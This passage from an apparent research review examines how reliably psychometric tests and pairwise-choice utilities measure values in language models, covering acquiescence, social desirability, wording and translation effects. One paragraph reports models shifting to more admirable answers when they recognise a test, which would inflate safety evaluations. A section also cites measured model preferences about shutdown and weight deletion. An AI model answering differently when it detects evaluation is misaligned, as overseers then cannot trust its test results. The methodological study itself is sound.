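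The component still explains 33.5% of the variance, because rescoring only multiplies ten columns of standardised answers by −1. Reversing the signs of those ten columns' weights gives the same weighted sum.

| | All items ordinary | Half reversed and rescored |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the total | 134 | 14 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.90 | −0.45 |
| First component's share | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Loadings on the component | 20 at 0.58 | 10 at 0.58, 10 at −0.58 |

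The signs of the loadings show that the component is an artefact. If models differed in honesty, all 20 rescored items would load in the same direction. Here, the positively keyed items all load in one direction and the reverse-keyed items all load in the other. A researcher who reports only the size of the component, or the absolute size of its loadings, leaves out this evidence.

Real answers may reflect both a value and acquiescence. If the two are independent and contribute t and a to the correlations between items, two items with the same keying correlate at t + a, and two with opposite keying correlate at t − a after rescoring. Correlations of 0.3 and 0.1 would then imply t = 0.2 and a = 0.1.

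Meyer and colleagues found almost exactly the predicted pattern across 29 personality and risk measures. On measures with few or no reversed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 across the 56 models, and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced measures, the average correlation was near zero and alpha was negative, falling to −0.52 on one behavioural task. The average correlation in the worked example is also near zero after rescoring, at −0.016. Across all 29 measures, those with a higher proportion of reversed items had lower average correlations between items (r = −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people).

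Behavioural tasks therefore need balancing too. In a choice between gambles, the risky option should sometimes be A and sometimes B. Otherwise, a model that favours one label will look consistently bold or cautious.

A factor model can also fit well when there is no value behind the factor. Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, asked 548 people how accurately seven invented adjectives, including "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. Alpha was 0.89, and a one-factor model had a comparative fit index of 0.99. For seven real adjectives describing extraversion, the index was lower, at 0.85. The answers to the invented words came from a mixture of people who chose the midpoint, people who disagreed and people who answered more or less at random. Comparing the factor model with one that sorts respondents into classes revealed this mixture.

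The same participants also rated seven meaningful statements that an earlier researcher had chosen because they were unrelated, and no factor appeared. A set like that would be a useful control for language models, because a factor among unrelated statements would probably come from a response style.

### Social desirability

Reversed items do not detect social desirability, the tendency to give answers that look good. A model with this tendency will agree that it tells the truth and disagree that it lies to get ahead, just as an honest model would. Meyer and colleagues point out that social desirability therefore appears as trait variance in their analysis.

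Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, detected this bias by varying how easily models could recognise the test. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, each in a new conversation. As the batches grew from one item to 20, GPT-4's scores moved towards the desirable end of every trait, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. When shown five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality test more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 what the test was had about the same effect as showing it five items at once.

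When the researchers reversed every item, GPT-4's shift shrank from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.54, so a tendency to agree with items may have caused some of the shift but not all of it. Alpha stayed above 0.8 for each trait, so it did not reveal this possible bias.

A shift in scores can create a factor only if its size differs between models, because adding the same constant to every model's score leaves the correlations unchanged. The shift between batches of one item and batches of ten ranged from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4. Differences like these can make scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness and any other admired quality rise together across models.

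Those models date from 2023 and early 2024, but newer ones can still change their profiles. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 characters with known traits, first instructed to answer honestly and then to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, scores shifted significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait.

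The researchers then had the models compare pairs of statements about different traits that raters found equally desirable. Only four of the 45 shifts remained significant. A similar test of honesty could pair a statement about telling the truth with an equally admirable one about kindness. The paired format, however, recovered the characters' assigned traits somewhat less accurately, perhaps partly because it collected half as many answers. The desirability ratings also came from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the models under test. Finally, the experiment measured how far models can shift on request, which may differ from how far they shift unprompted.

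*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on unprompted answers. Sociologists often reduce socially desirable answering by asking people to judge short descriptions that vary several attributes at once, which hides the study's purpose. The researchers gave four sets of these descriptions to people and to 11 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The human respondents kept more social distance from Muslims and people from mainly Muslim countries. Some models reversed the pattern and rated Syrians more favourably than Poles or Ukrainians.

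Weeber's team thinks naming a marginalised group triggers answers learned in post-training, and the effect was strongest in instruction-tuned models. Negative biases persisted in tasks that measured them less openly. Comparing explicit mentions of a group with indirect signals such as dialect can test for this.

Measures of values can have the same problem. A review by Ye and colleagues describes models that avoid claiming less admired values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but reveal them in response to indirect prompts. In data from Plisiecki and colleagues, scores on a questionnaire designed to detect desirable responding had an absolute correlation of 0.91 with the component that explains 47.1% of the variance. This supports the view that the component reflects desirable responding but does not establish it, because tests of empathy and mindfulness correlated with the component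 even more strongly.

### Near-duplicate wording

An item-specific response can look like a dimension if a test's items are all versions of the same question. For example, a test might use ten versions of one question about how lenient a model is about praising a friend's work. If the versions correlate at 0.8, alpha is 0.98 and one factor fits well, even though the test effectively contains a single item. Psychologists call such a factor a bloated specific.

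Arias and colleagues showed that statements need little content to get consistent answers. They took eight statements about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced "intelligence" with the nonsense word "gavagai". Alpha was 0.92 among 610 people. Of these, 81% had given the word their own meaning and applied it to eight nearly identical statements. Among those who gave it no meaning, alpha was 0.55.

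The gavagai scale is also one of the 45 questionnaires that Plisiecki and colleagues gave to language models. Its first factor explained 27.9% of the variance in the models' answers, more than the first factor of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire or the Schwartz Values Survey. The first factor of a short scale of close paraphrases tends to explain more of the variance, so the percentage is poor evidence of a value.

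Questionnaire items that overlap in wording are easy to find by comparing texts. For example, Plisiecki's team excluded one questionnaire because it shared 33 of its 36 items with another. Items that overlap only in meaning are harder to find. *Culture Blind Leadership Research* describes earlier work on leadership surveys in which the correlations between people's answers tended towards a pattern predicted by the items' meanings.

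Some similarity between items is legitimate, because statements about honesty should resemble each other more than they resemble statements about thrift. The better check is therefore whether the factor predicts answers to new items that share the theme but not the wording or the situation. For example, if a factor built from questions about praising friends reflects honesty, it should help predict what a model will advise about a false expense claim.

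### What chance produces

Parallel analysis uses random tables to find how large a first component chance would produce, but a formula gives a good approximation. For n independent respondents and p unrelated scores, the largest eigenvalue should fall near

(1 + √(p/(n − 1)))²

With 50 respondents and 45 scores, this upper edge is 3.8, or 8.5% of the variance. In samples this small, the largest eigenvalue averages slightly less than the edge, so the chance benchmark is about 8%. The component that Plisiecki's team found is nearly six times as large, so it must reflect real covariation.

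Exceeding the benchmark shows only that the scores are related. For 20 items and 50 respondents, the benchmark is about 12% of the variance, and the component made purely of acquiescence would easily exceed it at 33.5%.

The calculation also assumes that the 50 respondents are independent. Language models often share a developer or training data, and some are trained on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. If the 50 models were ten independent models and four exact copies of each, unrelated scores would produce a first component holding about 20% of the variance. If they were 25 copies each of two models, all the items on which the two differed would correlate perfectly with each other, and one component would hold 100%.

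Plisiecki's 50 models came from 16 developers. Treating each developer's models as copies of one another would raise the benchmark to only about 20%, and models from the same developer in fact differed widely. Shared developers therefore cannot explain the 47.1%, but data shared across developers is harder to rule out as an explanation.

Researchers can test whether a factor depends on one developer's models by repeating the analysis without them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* did this for each of 17 developers. Its verbosity factor changed substantially without OpenAI's four models. The congruence with the original loadings was 0.61, well below the usual standard of 0.95 for calling two factors equivalent. The other four factors remained stable.

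### Repeated runs and long questionnaires

Counting repeated runs of a model as separate respondents makes weak factors look significant. With 240 items, chance alone produces a first eigenvalue of about 16 for 25 independent models, but about 3 for 375 independent respondents. A researcher who runs each of 25 models 15 times and treats the results as 375 respondents will use 3 as the threshold and accept factors that chance could easily have produced.

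Repeated runs of a model may also add very little information. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer to a key question in at least 99% of runs in six of 14 studies, although people's answers varied widely.

The remedy is to average each model's runs into one row. The 25-model study first weighted each run by 1/15, so that every model counted once, and then repeated the analysis on the averages. The same five factors appeared, with congruences of at least 0.99.

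Averaging does not solve the problem of having more items than models. The clearest case is the coping questionnaire in the Plisiecki study, which only two models answered in full. Two points always lie on a line, so the first component explained 100% of the variance.

Larger samples can also mislead, and the error is harder to notice. Suppose 25 models answer 240 items, and every answer is perfectly repeatable but unrelated to the model's other answers. The models then have only item-specific responses, with no value dimension behind them. The first principal component would still explain about 7% of the variance by chance. If a researcher kept only the items that loaded on it at 0.40 or more, about 30 would remain, and their Cronbach's alpha would be roughly 0.9. Rerunning the same models would reproduce the result, because their answers are fixed.

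The five factors in the 25-model study are probably stronger than that. They use 100 of the original 240 items, and their alphas imply average correlations of 0.45 to 0.59 between items on the same factor, compared with about 0.26 in the chance example. But both halves of the main replication used the same 25 models, so the decisive check is to fix the items and their weights and then test them on models that weren't used to choose them.

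### Real covariation under the wrong name

A factor can pass all these checks and still not represent a value. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed ability tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard. A conventional factor analysis produced one dominant factor that looked like a general ability but appeared to stand in for model size. When Kearns explicitly let size influence the abilities, that factor disappeared and the statistical model fitted the data better relative to its complexity.

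If larger models understand complicated scenarios better, their answers to many honesty items may improve together even if they favour honesty no more than smaller models do.

Each check has a blind spot, so a researcher needs several of them:

| Possible source | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Reverse half the items and inspect the signs of the loadings | Social desirability |
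| Social desirability | Compare statements matched for desirability | A preference for the left or right option |
| Near-duplicate wording | Predict answers to new items about different situations | A response style that affects all items |
| Related models | Repeat the analysis without each developer | Training data shared across developers |
| Repeated runs | Average the runs into one row per model | Dependence between models |
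| More items than models | Fix the scoring and test new models | Biases that the new models share |
| Model size | Compare models of similar size | Training differences that also affect many answers |

### Response tendencies as real properties

Defenders of these measurements can reply that a stable response tendency is itself a fact about a model. Meyer and colleagues found that each model's bias was stable in direction and size, although more so within one kind of test than between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. A model that favours high ratings will probably also judge other models' work leniently, and one that prefers option B could choose badly whenever A is better.

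A tendency to give more admirable answers when a model detects a test matters even more for safety, because it would make safety evaluations overstate how well the model behaves elsewhere. Salecha's team measured a similar tendency, which a developer would want to know about whether or not it reflects a value.

A biased answer can also be real behaviour. In one task used by Weeber and colleagues, the respondent says how likely they would be to hire a described applicant. If a company used a model to screen applicants in the same format, a preference that researchers attribute to social desirability would affect who gets an interview.

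This argument justifies measuring response tendencies, but not calling them honesty or benevolence, because those names imply predictions that may not hold. A model that values honesty should stay honest when nothing suggests a test, but a model that mainly gives answers that look good may not stay honest then. More training on admirable answers could also raise the second model's honesty score without making it lie less.

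## How far answers move when a question is reworded, reordered or translated

A form-level change rewords, reorders, translates or reformats a question without changing its meaning. If a value dimension drives a model's answers, such changes should have little effect on them. How much the answers can move before a score becomes unreliable depends on how much of their variance comes from each source.

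### Splitting the variance

Suppose that many models answer many items, each in several wordings. Every model may agree more with some statements than with others, or more under one wording than another. These shared differences do not distinguish one model from another. The rest of the variance has four parts:

- Model: a model's general tendency to score high or low, whatever the item or wording.
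- Model × item: its tendency to answer a particular item higher or lower than its general level predicts, in every wording. This is the item-specific response.
- Model × prompt: its tendency to score higher or lower on all items under a particular wording.
- Remainder: its reaction to one item in one wording, plus random variation between runs.

In an invented example, the shares are 0.10, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.45. Only 10% of the variance in a single answer then comes from anything general about the model. An average does better, because each of the other parts shrinks with the number of things averaged:

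reliability = model / (model + model × item / items + model × prompt / wordings + remainder / (items × wordings))

With 40 items in 5 wordings each, this is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.002), or 0.82.

| Test | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 item, 1 wording | 0.10 |
| 1 item, 5 wordings | 0.17 |
| 40 items, 1 wording | 0.58 |
| 40 items, 5 wordings | 0.82 |

With a single wording, reliability would rise only to 0.67 even with unlimited items, because adding items does not average out the model × prompt variance.

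An average can therefore be reliable even when each answer is a weak indicator, as in the studies of children's honesty. The 200-answer average would still explain only about 8% of the variance in models' answers to one new question. Its reliability also doesn't show what it measures. In the earlier example of a test that measured only agreement, the model share would be 0.30, and all of it would come from acquiescence.

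In this example, two wordings of the same item correlate at 0.50, the sum of the model and model × item shares, while different items in different wordings correlate at only 0.10. A model can answer paraphrases of a question fairly consistently even when those answers barely predict its answers to other questions, so consistency across paraphrases is not evidence of a value dimension.

The model × item share is only an upper limit on item-specific response, because unequal loadings on a shared dimension also increase it. The same is true of Kriegmair and Wulff's word ratings.

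Real shares can be even less favourable than the invented ones. *Measure what Matters* (2025) analysed how personas played by a model answered situational judgement tests, which describe a situation and ask what the respondent would do. Differences between personas explained 3.75% of the variance, differences between scenarios explained 38.93%, and the residual was 57.32%. Excluding the scenario differences, which all personas share, differences between personas account for about 6% of the remaining variance. A persona's score would therefore have to be averaged over about 61 scenarios to reach a reliability of 0.80. According to the paper, the residual includes each persona's particular reactions to particular scenarios as well as noise.

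Averaging over wordings also requires the wordings to be interchangeable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all versions of a prompt to measure the same construct and use the same answer format and scoring method. If one judge model scores every answer, adding wordings does not reduce that judge's influence.

### Shared shifts and changes of rank

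If a friendlier prompt raises every model's score by half a point, the models keep their order. A developer choosing between two of them would reach the same decision, although whether either one scores above the human average might change. If the prompt raises some models' scores and lowers others, the comparison between models changes too.

Generalisability theory, the branch of psychometrics behind this decomposition, has a coefficient for each purpose. The relative coefficient counts only interactions with the respondent as error, while the absolute coefficient also counts shifts that all respondents share. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives both formulas, with patients in place of models.

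In the invented example, suppose that rewording also shifts all models' scores by the same amount, with a variance of 0.20 across wordings. Averaged over five wordings, this adds 0.04 to the absolute error variance. The relative coefficient stays at 0.82, but the absolute one falls to 0.62, before counting shared differences between items. If a study reports only how far scores moved, readers cannot tell which coefficient has fallen.

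### Tests from 2023 to 2025

Early models often failed to give a valid answer at all, a more basic problem than inconsistency. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, put 693 yes-or-no questions from 39 questionnaires to 17 models. Adding one space after the prompt's final colon cut Falcon-7B's valid answers from 100% to zero. After similar changes to spacing, punctuation and layout, GPT-4 kept its original answer 88% to 95% of the time.

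The team then reversed the order of the options, replaced "yes" and "no" with "true" and "false", and negated the statements in two ways. Of the 15 models in this test, only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 0.6 on all four kinds of consistency, which is only slightly above the 0.5 that random answers score. Most failures came from negation, which works like reverse keying and reveals which models answer yes to everything.

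Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found similar problems with the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire that places people on economic and social scales. Most earlier studies had forced models to choose one of the listed options. Models gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced to choose. Their answers also varied with how the prompt forced a choice, with paraphrasing, and with whether they could respond in open-ended text.

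*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) reports a result more favourable to stable values. It compares answers to 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, answer formats and four languages. Its measure of inconsistency is 0 when the answer probabilities never change and about 0.46 when a model switches completely from support to opposition. Llama 3 averaged 0.19 across related questions, compared with 0.29 for people. Its score varied by topic and was about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights.

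Moore and colleagues' comparison with people favours the models because it records a model's answer as a set of probabilities but a person's as a single choice. A model that gives "yes" a 75% probability every time scores as perfectly consistent, while a person who says yes three times out of four does not. This scoring also makes it harder to interpret their finding that base models are more consistent than fine-tuned ones, because a model that is evenly split on every question would also get a perfect score.

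Acquiescence may partly explain why models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics. In the American questions in English, "yes" meant support for the topic in 94% of uncontroversial cases and 65% of controversial ones. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore look much more consistent on uncontroversial topics.

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, tested directly whether the order of respondents stays the same. They had 21 models play Tolkien characters or real people, hold a short simulated conversation about a topic such as chess or grammar, and then complete a 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values. Adding a conversation changes more than the form of a question, but these topics should have no bearing on values.

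Rank-order stability is the correlation between how the characters a model plays rank on one value, such as benevolence, after one conversation and how they rank after another. Ipsative stability is the corresponding correlation for the order of the ten values within one respondent. The most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had a rank-order stability of 0.43 when playing fictional characters and 0.50 when playing real people. Humans followed from age 20 to 28 had a rank-order stability of 0.66.

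When one model played fictional characters in conversations that grew from 3 to 43 messages, the characters' rank-order stability (how consistently they ranked against one another on a value) fell from 0.42 to 0.15. Their ipsative stability (how consistently each character ranked its own values) held steady. The characters were drifting towards the same profile. A respondent's values can therefore stay in the same order while the differences between respondents disappear. Because one model played all the characters, the study does not show whether different models keep their rank relative to one another.

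*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined surveys that compare models with human cultures. It tested whether models' answers are stable and whether a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues also agrees with it on others. The second test is close to asking whether the answers share a dimension. A later paper by Nguyen and Ahmad describes unstable answers, agreement that did not extend to other issues, and failures to adopt a requested culture's views among the five frontier models in the study.

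*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these tests, PERSIST, which collected more than two million responses from 25 open models. The models took the Big Five Inventory and a test of dark traits with the questions in 250 random orders. Reordering alone shifted scores by an average of 20% of the scale. Larger models varied less, but those with over 400 billion parameters still had standard deviations above 0.4 on five-point scales.

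In the main experiments, each model saw its earlier questions and answers, so reordering the questions also changed the context for each one. Including this history made answers vary much more in models with fewer than 50 billion parameters but less in larger ones. Paraphrasing changed answers less than reordering did in the smaller models and more in the larger ones, although only four models in that comparison had at least 50 billion parameters.

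Reasoning before answering did not reliably make answers more consistent. It increased variation on versions of the questionnaires adapted for language models, because models reached different justifications, and then different answers, from run to run. However, the reasoning experiments used a temperature of 0.6 and the others used 0, so random sampling may account for some of the increase.

Variation in single answers cannot establish Tosato and colleagues' conclusion that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour, because a model's average over several items can vary much less than its single answers. If its answers to nine items vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.4, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.13. The average would vary more if a new order shifted all nine answers in the same direction. Whether either amount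 of variation matters for comparing models depends on how far apart their averages are.

### Wording and answer options in 2026

In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared how consistently models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answered different versions of factual questions and of questions about beliefs and values. They defined consistency as the share of a question's versions that received its most common answer. It averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for belief questions.

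| Change | Factual questions | Belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Replacing words with near-synonyms affected both kinds of question about equally. Belief questions were less stable mostly because of how the prompt presented the answers.

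The figures for option order may understate how consistent the models are. A model that knows a fact should choose it wherever it appears in the list, so 0.485 is surprisingly low for factual questions. Kamal and colleagues say they converted substituted labels back to the original letters, but they don't say whether they matched shuffled options by content. If they compared only letters, a model that chose the same answer in every order would look inconsistent.

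Other evidence on option order is mixed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) also found that option labels and order had larger effects than the framing of the question, including in ordinary instruction-tuned models. But when *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings, reversed its options, the average score moved by only 0.03 in both its multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Models' scores under the two orders correlated at 0.93 for multiple-choice questions and 0.73 for open-ended ones, so the models' relative positions changed more in the open-ended format. Some of that difference may be random variation in free text.

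Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared this kind of noise with the differences between models. They gave 12 models ten questions from international value surveys, using 30 system prompts in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For each model and question, they computed:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across random seeds + spread across prompts) / spread between models

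Each spread is a standard deviation. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 usable model-question pairs (42%). GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable, given on a ten-point scale, had a standard deviation of 1.23 points across prompts.

The 42% overstates the difficulty of comparing models, partly because adding standard deviations exaggerates the noise. If the two sources of noise each have half the standard deviation found between models, the ratio is 1, but if they are independent, their combined variance is only half the variance between models. The ratio also counts shared shifts as noise, although equal shifts would leave the models' order unchanged. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone moved models towards secular and self-expressive values, but some models moved much more than others. A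 change of tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on a map of cultural values, a distance comparable to that between countries, and Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11.

*GYROval* (2026) ranked 20 models on two value axes and changed the test in four ways. The rankings always agreed better than chance. Models near the top and bottom mostly stayed there, though T-lite went from 19th to 4th on one axis after a change in how models were asked for a decision. Models in the middle moved 9 to 14 places, possibly because their scores are close, so that a small change in score can move a model many places.

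Newer models may be getting harder to rank. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and found that the models' value profiles clustered more tightly than people's do. If the differences between models shrink and the noise does not, reliability falls. In the invented example, halving the variance between models from 0.10 to 0.05 would reduce the reliability of the 200-answer average from 0.82 to 0.69.

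Zhang and colleagues describe a model's answers as fluctuating ("swing") around a centre that resists correction ("rigidity"). In one of their tasks, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted the emoji in a tweet. The models gave inconsistent answers to over half the questions across five runs at a low temperature. They still repeated their most common answer more often than that answer was correct, by 39 percentage points for GPT-4o and 53 for DeepSeek-V3.

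Consistently predicting the wrong emoji is weak evidence that a model holds a value. The team's value-survey data are more relevant, but item-specific responses could also produce a stable average profile.

Some recent models give largely consistent answers when a question is asked in different ways. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which of 32 attributes they would want improved. Of 384 comparisons between ways of asking, 26 showed a significant shift. Sixteen of those came from asking about another AI assistant instead of the model itself, which is a different question. A non-significant result does not prove that the answers stayed the same, but these models are much more stable than the 2023 models that could fail to answer because of an extra space in the prompt.

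### Translation

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether the language of a question affects a model's answers. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten models the 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values in English and Chinese. The correlation between each model's English and Chinese profiles was between 0.954 and 0.991, and the paper concludes that language makes practically no difference.

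These correlations measure ipsative stability, so they have the same weakness as the profile correlations that Ye and colleagues reported. Translation could reverse the order of two models on benevolence and still leave each model's correlation above 0.95.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* is a broader study, which gave seven questionnaires to nine models five times in each language. Scores in Chinese tended to be higher for loyalty, authority and purity, and lower for fairness and agreeableness. But the shifts varied widely in size between models, and sometimes in direction. GPT-5.4 changed least, while both Gemini 2.5 Flash models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 changed more. Subtracting the same amount from every model's Chinese scores would therefore not make scores in the two languages comparable.

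Repeated runs of one model were still much closer to each other than to other models' runs, and the researchers could identify a model from its answers and the items it left unanswered. This does not show that models have stable value dimensions, because a model with a fixed, separate response to each item would be just as easy to identify.

Unanswered items complicate the comparison between English and Chinese. Even after retries, models failed to give a valid answer to 17.16% of items in English and 9.48% in Chinese. For Kimi-K2, the figures were 34.06% and 6.45%. Its English average therefore leaves out many items that its Chinese average includes, which may explain part of any apparent change in values. Comparing only the items answered in both languages would remove that problem, but those items might not represent the whole test.

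### When the instrument changes too

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) kept the subject matter fixed and changed the basic method, not just the wording. Eight models evaluated 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown, repetitive work and loss of memory between conversations. Hung used five instruments, including forced choices, direct requests for an exchange rate, and offers of points at an increasing cost. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave too many unusable answers, so the decomposition of measured preferences covers only the other five.

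| Source of variance | Share | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 17.9% | Preferences that the models share |
| Instrument × outcome | 29.7% | Shifts that affect all models alike |
| Model × outcome | 2.7% | A model's own preferences, whatever the instrument |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 18.6% | Preferences that depend on the instrument |
| Repeats | 31.1% | Variation when the same question is asked again |

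Standardising the scores removed any general tendency a model had to accept or reject everything, so the study cannot test for a single dimension behind the 15 outcomes. The model × outcome row corresponds to the item-specific part of the earlier decomposition. The two rows that distinguish one model's preferences from another's account for 21.3% of the variance, and about seven-eighths of that depended on the instrument.

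Repeating the questions more often would hardly improve reliability. With five instruments and five repeats, the reliability of a model's preferences across the 15 outcomes was 0.35. Doubling the repeats would raise it to 0.38, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.52. Similar methods did agree. Forced choices correlated at 0.99 with models' predictions of those choices, but at −0.29 and 0.01 with the two instruments that offered points with a drawback attached. Hung acknowledges that a scoring error in one of those two instruments could explain the −0.29.

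Reliability also varied widely between outcomes. It was 0.89 for whether a model would keep or lose human oversight, but zero for deletion of its weights. These estimates are rough because they cover only five models. Changing the deployment context can also affect answers more than rewording the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), rewording significantly moved 8.9% of the country rankings tested in Llama 3.3 70B, while changing the context moved 35.6%.

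## Utilities fitted to pairwise choices and what a change of task does to them

Researchers who distrust rating scales often ask a model to choose between two outcomes instead. This removes any bias towards high ratings, and asking each question in both orders balances out a preference for option A. Hung compared five instruments and showed that forced choices can still give different results from other methods. Researchers have nevertheless used forced choices to support some of the boldest claims about values in language models, including that GPT-4o values a life in one country several times as much as a life in another.

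### From choices to a scale

The usual scaling method is the Thurstonian model. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) traces it to the law of comparative judgment, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. Each outcome has a mean utility μ and a spread σ. In every comparison, each outcome's utility is a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and spread, and the outcome with the higher draw wins. The chance of choosing A over B is therefore

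P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into a probability of 0.50 and 1 into 0.84. Suppose a language model's choices among three outcomes give these invented values:

| Outcome | Mean utility | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty falls by 10% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| You receive $500,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| You receive a kayak | −0.5 | 0.6 |

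The first two means differ by 0.5, and the combined spread is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model should choose the fall in poverty over the money with probability Φ(0.5) = 0.69. It should choose the money over the kayak with probability Φ(1) = 0.84, and the fall in poverty over the kayak with probability Φ(1.5/0.85) = 0.96.

The method fits two numbers for each outcome. With three outcomes, those six numbers can match almost any set of answers that doesn't contain a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A). With 500 outcomes, 1,000 numbers have to account for choices between 124,750 possible pairs, so the method can fail to fit them. Researchers fit the utilities to some pairs and check how well those utilities predict the choices in other pairs.

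The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 3 to every mean, or doubling every mean and spread, doesn't change any of the predictions. Calling one outcome twice as good as another therefore makes no sense until someone has chosen a zero.

### Orderly choices without a value dimension

A good fit shows that one language model's choices follow a consistent order, but it doesn't show that a value dimension lies behind them. The Thurstonian model would also predict almost perfectly the choices of a program that always picked the alphabetically first outcome. The single scale comes from the method, because any consistent order fits on a line.

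Finding a value dimension also requires utilities from many models, because a utility scale comes from one respondent's choices. Two models could both be perfectly coherent even if one favoured candour from companies but not between friends, and the other did the reverse. To look for an honesty dimension, researchers would have to check whether models that assign a higher utility to one honest outcome also tend to assign higher utilities to others.

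A ranking of the items that all models share cannot provide that evidence, because in the one-factor model the shared ranking is part of the item means, which don't affect the correlations between items.

### The case for emergent value systems

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utilities for 23 language models, 18 of them open. Their 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model pairs of outcomes and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. An adaptive procedure chose the pairs, concentrating on close comparisons, and by default it uses about 9,000 pairs for 500 outcomes.

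The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better in more capable models. In the conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues report a correlation of 0.76 between this accuracy and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Accuracy was 92.0% for GPT-4o and 50.3% for a simulated respondent that answered at random. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest models.

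Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense". As further evidence of order, they report that in more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

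These results show that the choices aren't random, but coherence could rise with MMLU scores simply because a model has to understand two outcomes to compare them consistently, and larger models understand more. Every model may have absorbed the same ordinary ranking, with lives above money and money above debt, which weaker models apply less accurately. The utilities of more capable models were also more alike, as we would expect if this were true. The team suspects that the models' shared training data causes this convergence.

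The coherence replicates in newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted separate utilities for religions, animal species, countries and policies in seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Across the 28 combinations of model and set, accuracy on held-out pairs averaged 0.944 and was at least 0.889 in every case. Three of the four sets describe numbers of people or animals saved, so a preference for larger numbers may account for some of the accuracy. However, accuracy still averaged 0.921 for policies, which have no such counts.

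Zhou and Ackerman question whether these preferences motivate anything. They told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay or other text won a competition. Blind judges preferred the text written for the higher-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Text written after direct encouragement to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement.

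### Robustness tests and probes

The robustness tests in *Utility Engineering* covered GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Utilities correlated strongly across seven languages and across changes of spelling, phrasing and option labels. When the choices came after long excerpts from software-engineering tasks, the tracked utilities barely drifted.

High correlations across the whole list are weak evidence that the finer order is stable, because the outcomes range from a free kayak to an asteroid impact and moving one a few places hardly changes the correlation. The programming test is also narrow, because the model only read about a bug and then answered an unrelated question, rather than making a choice as part of the programming work.

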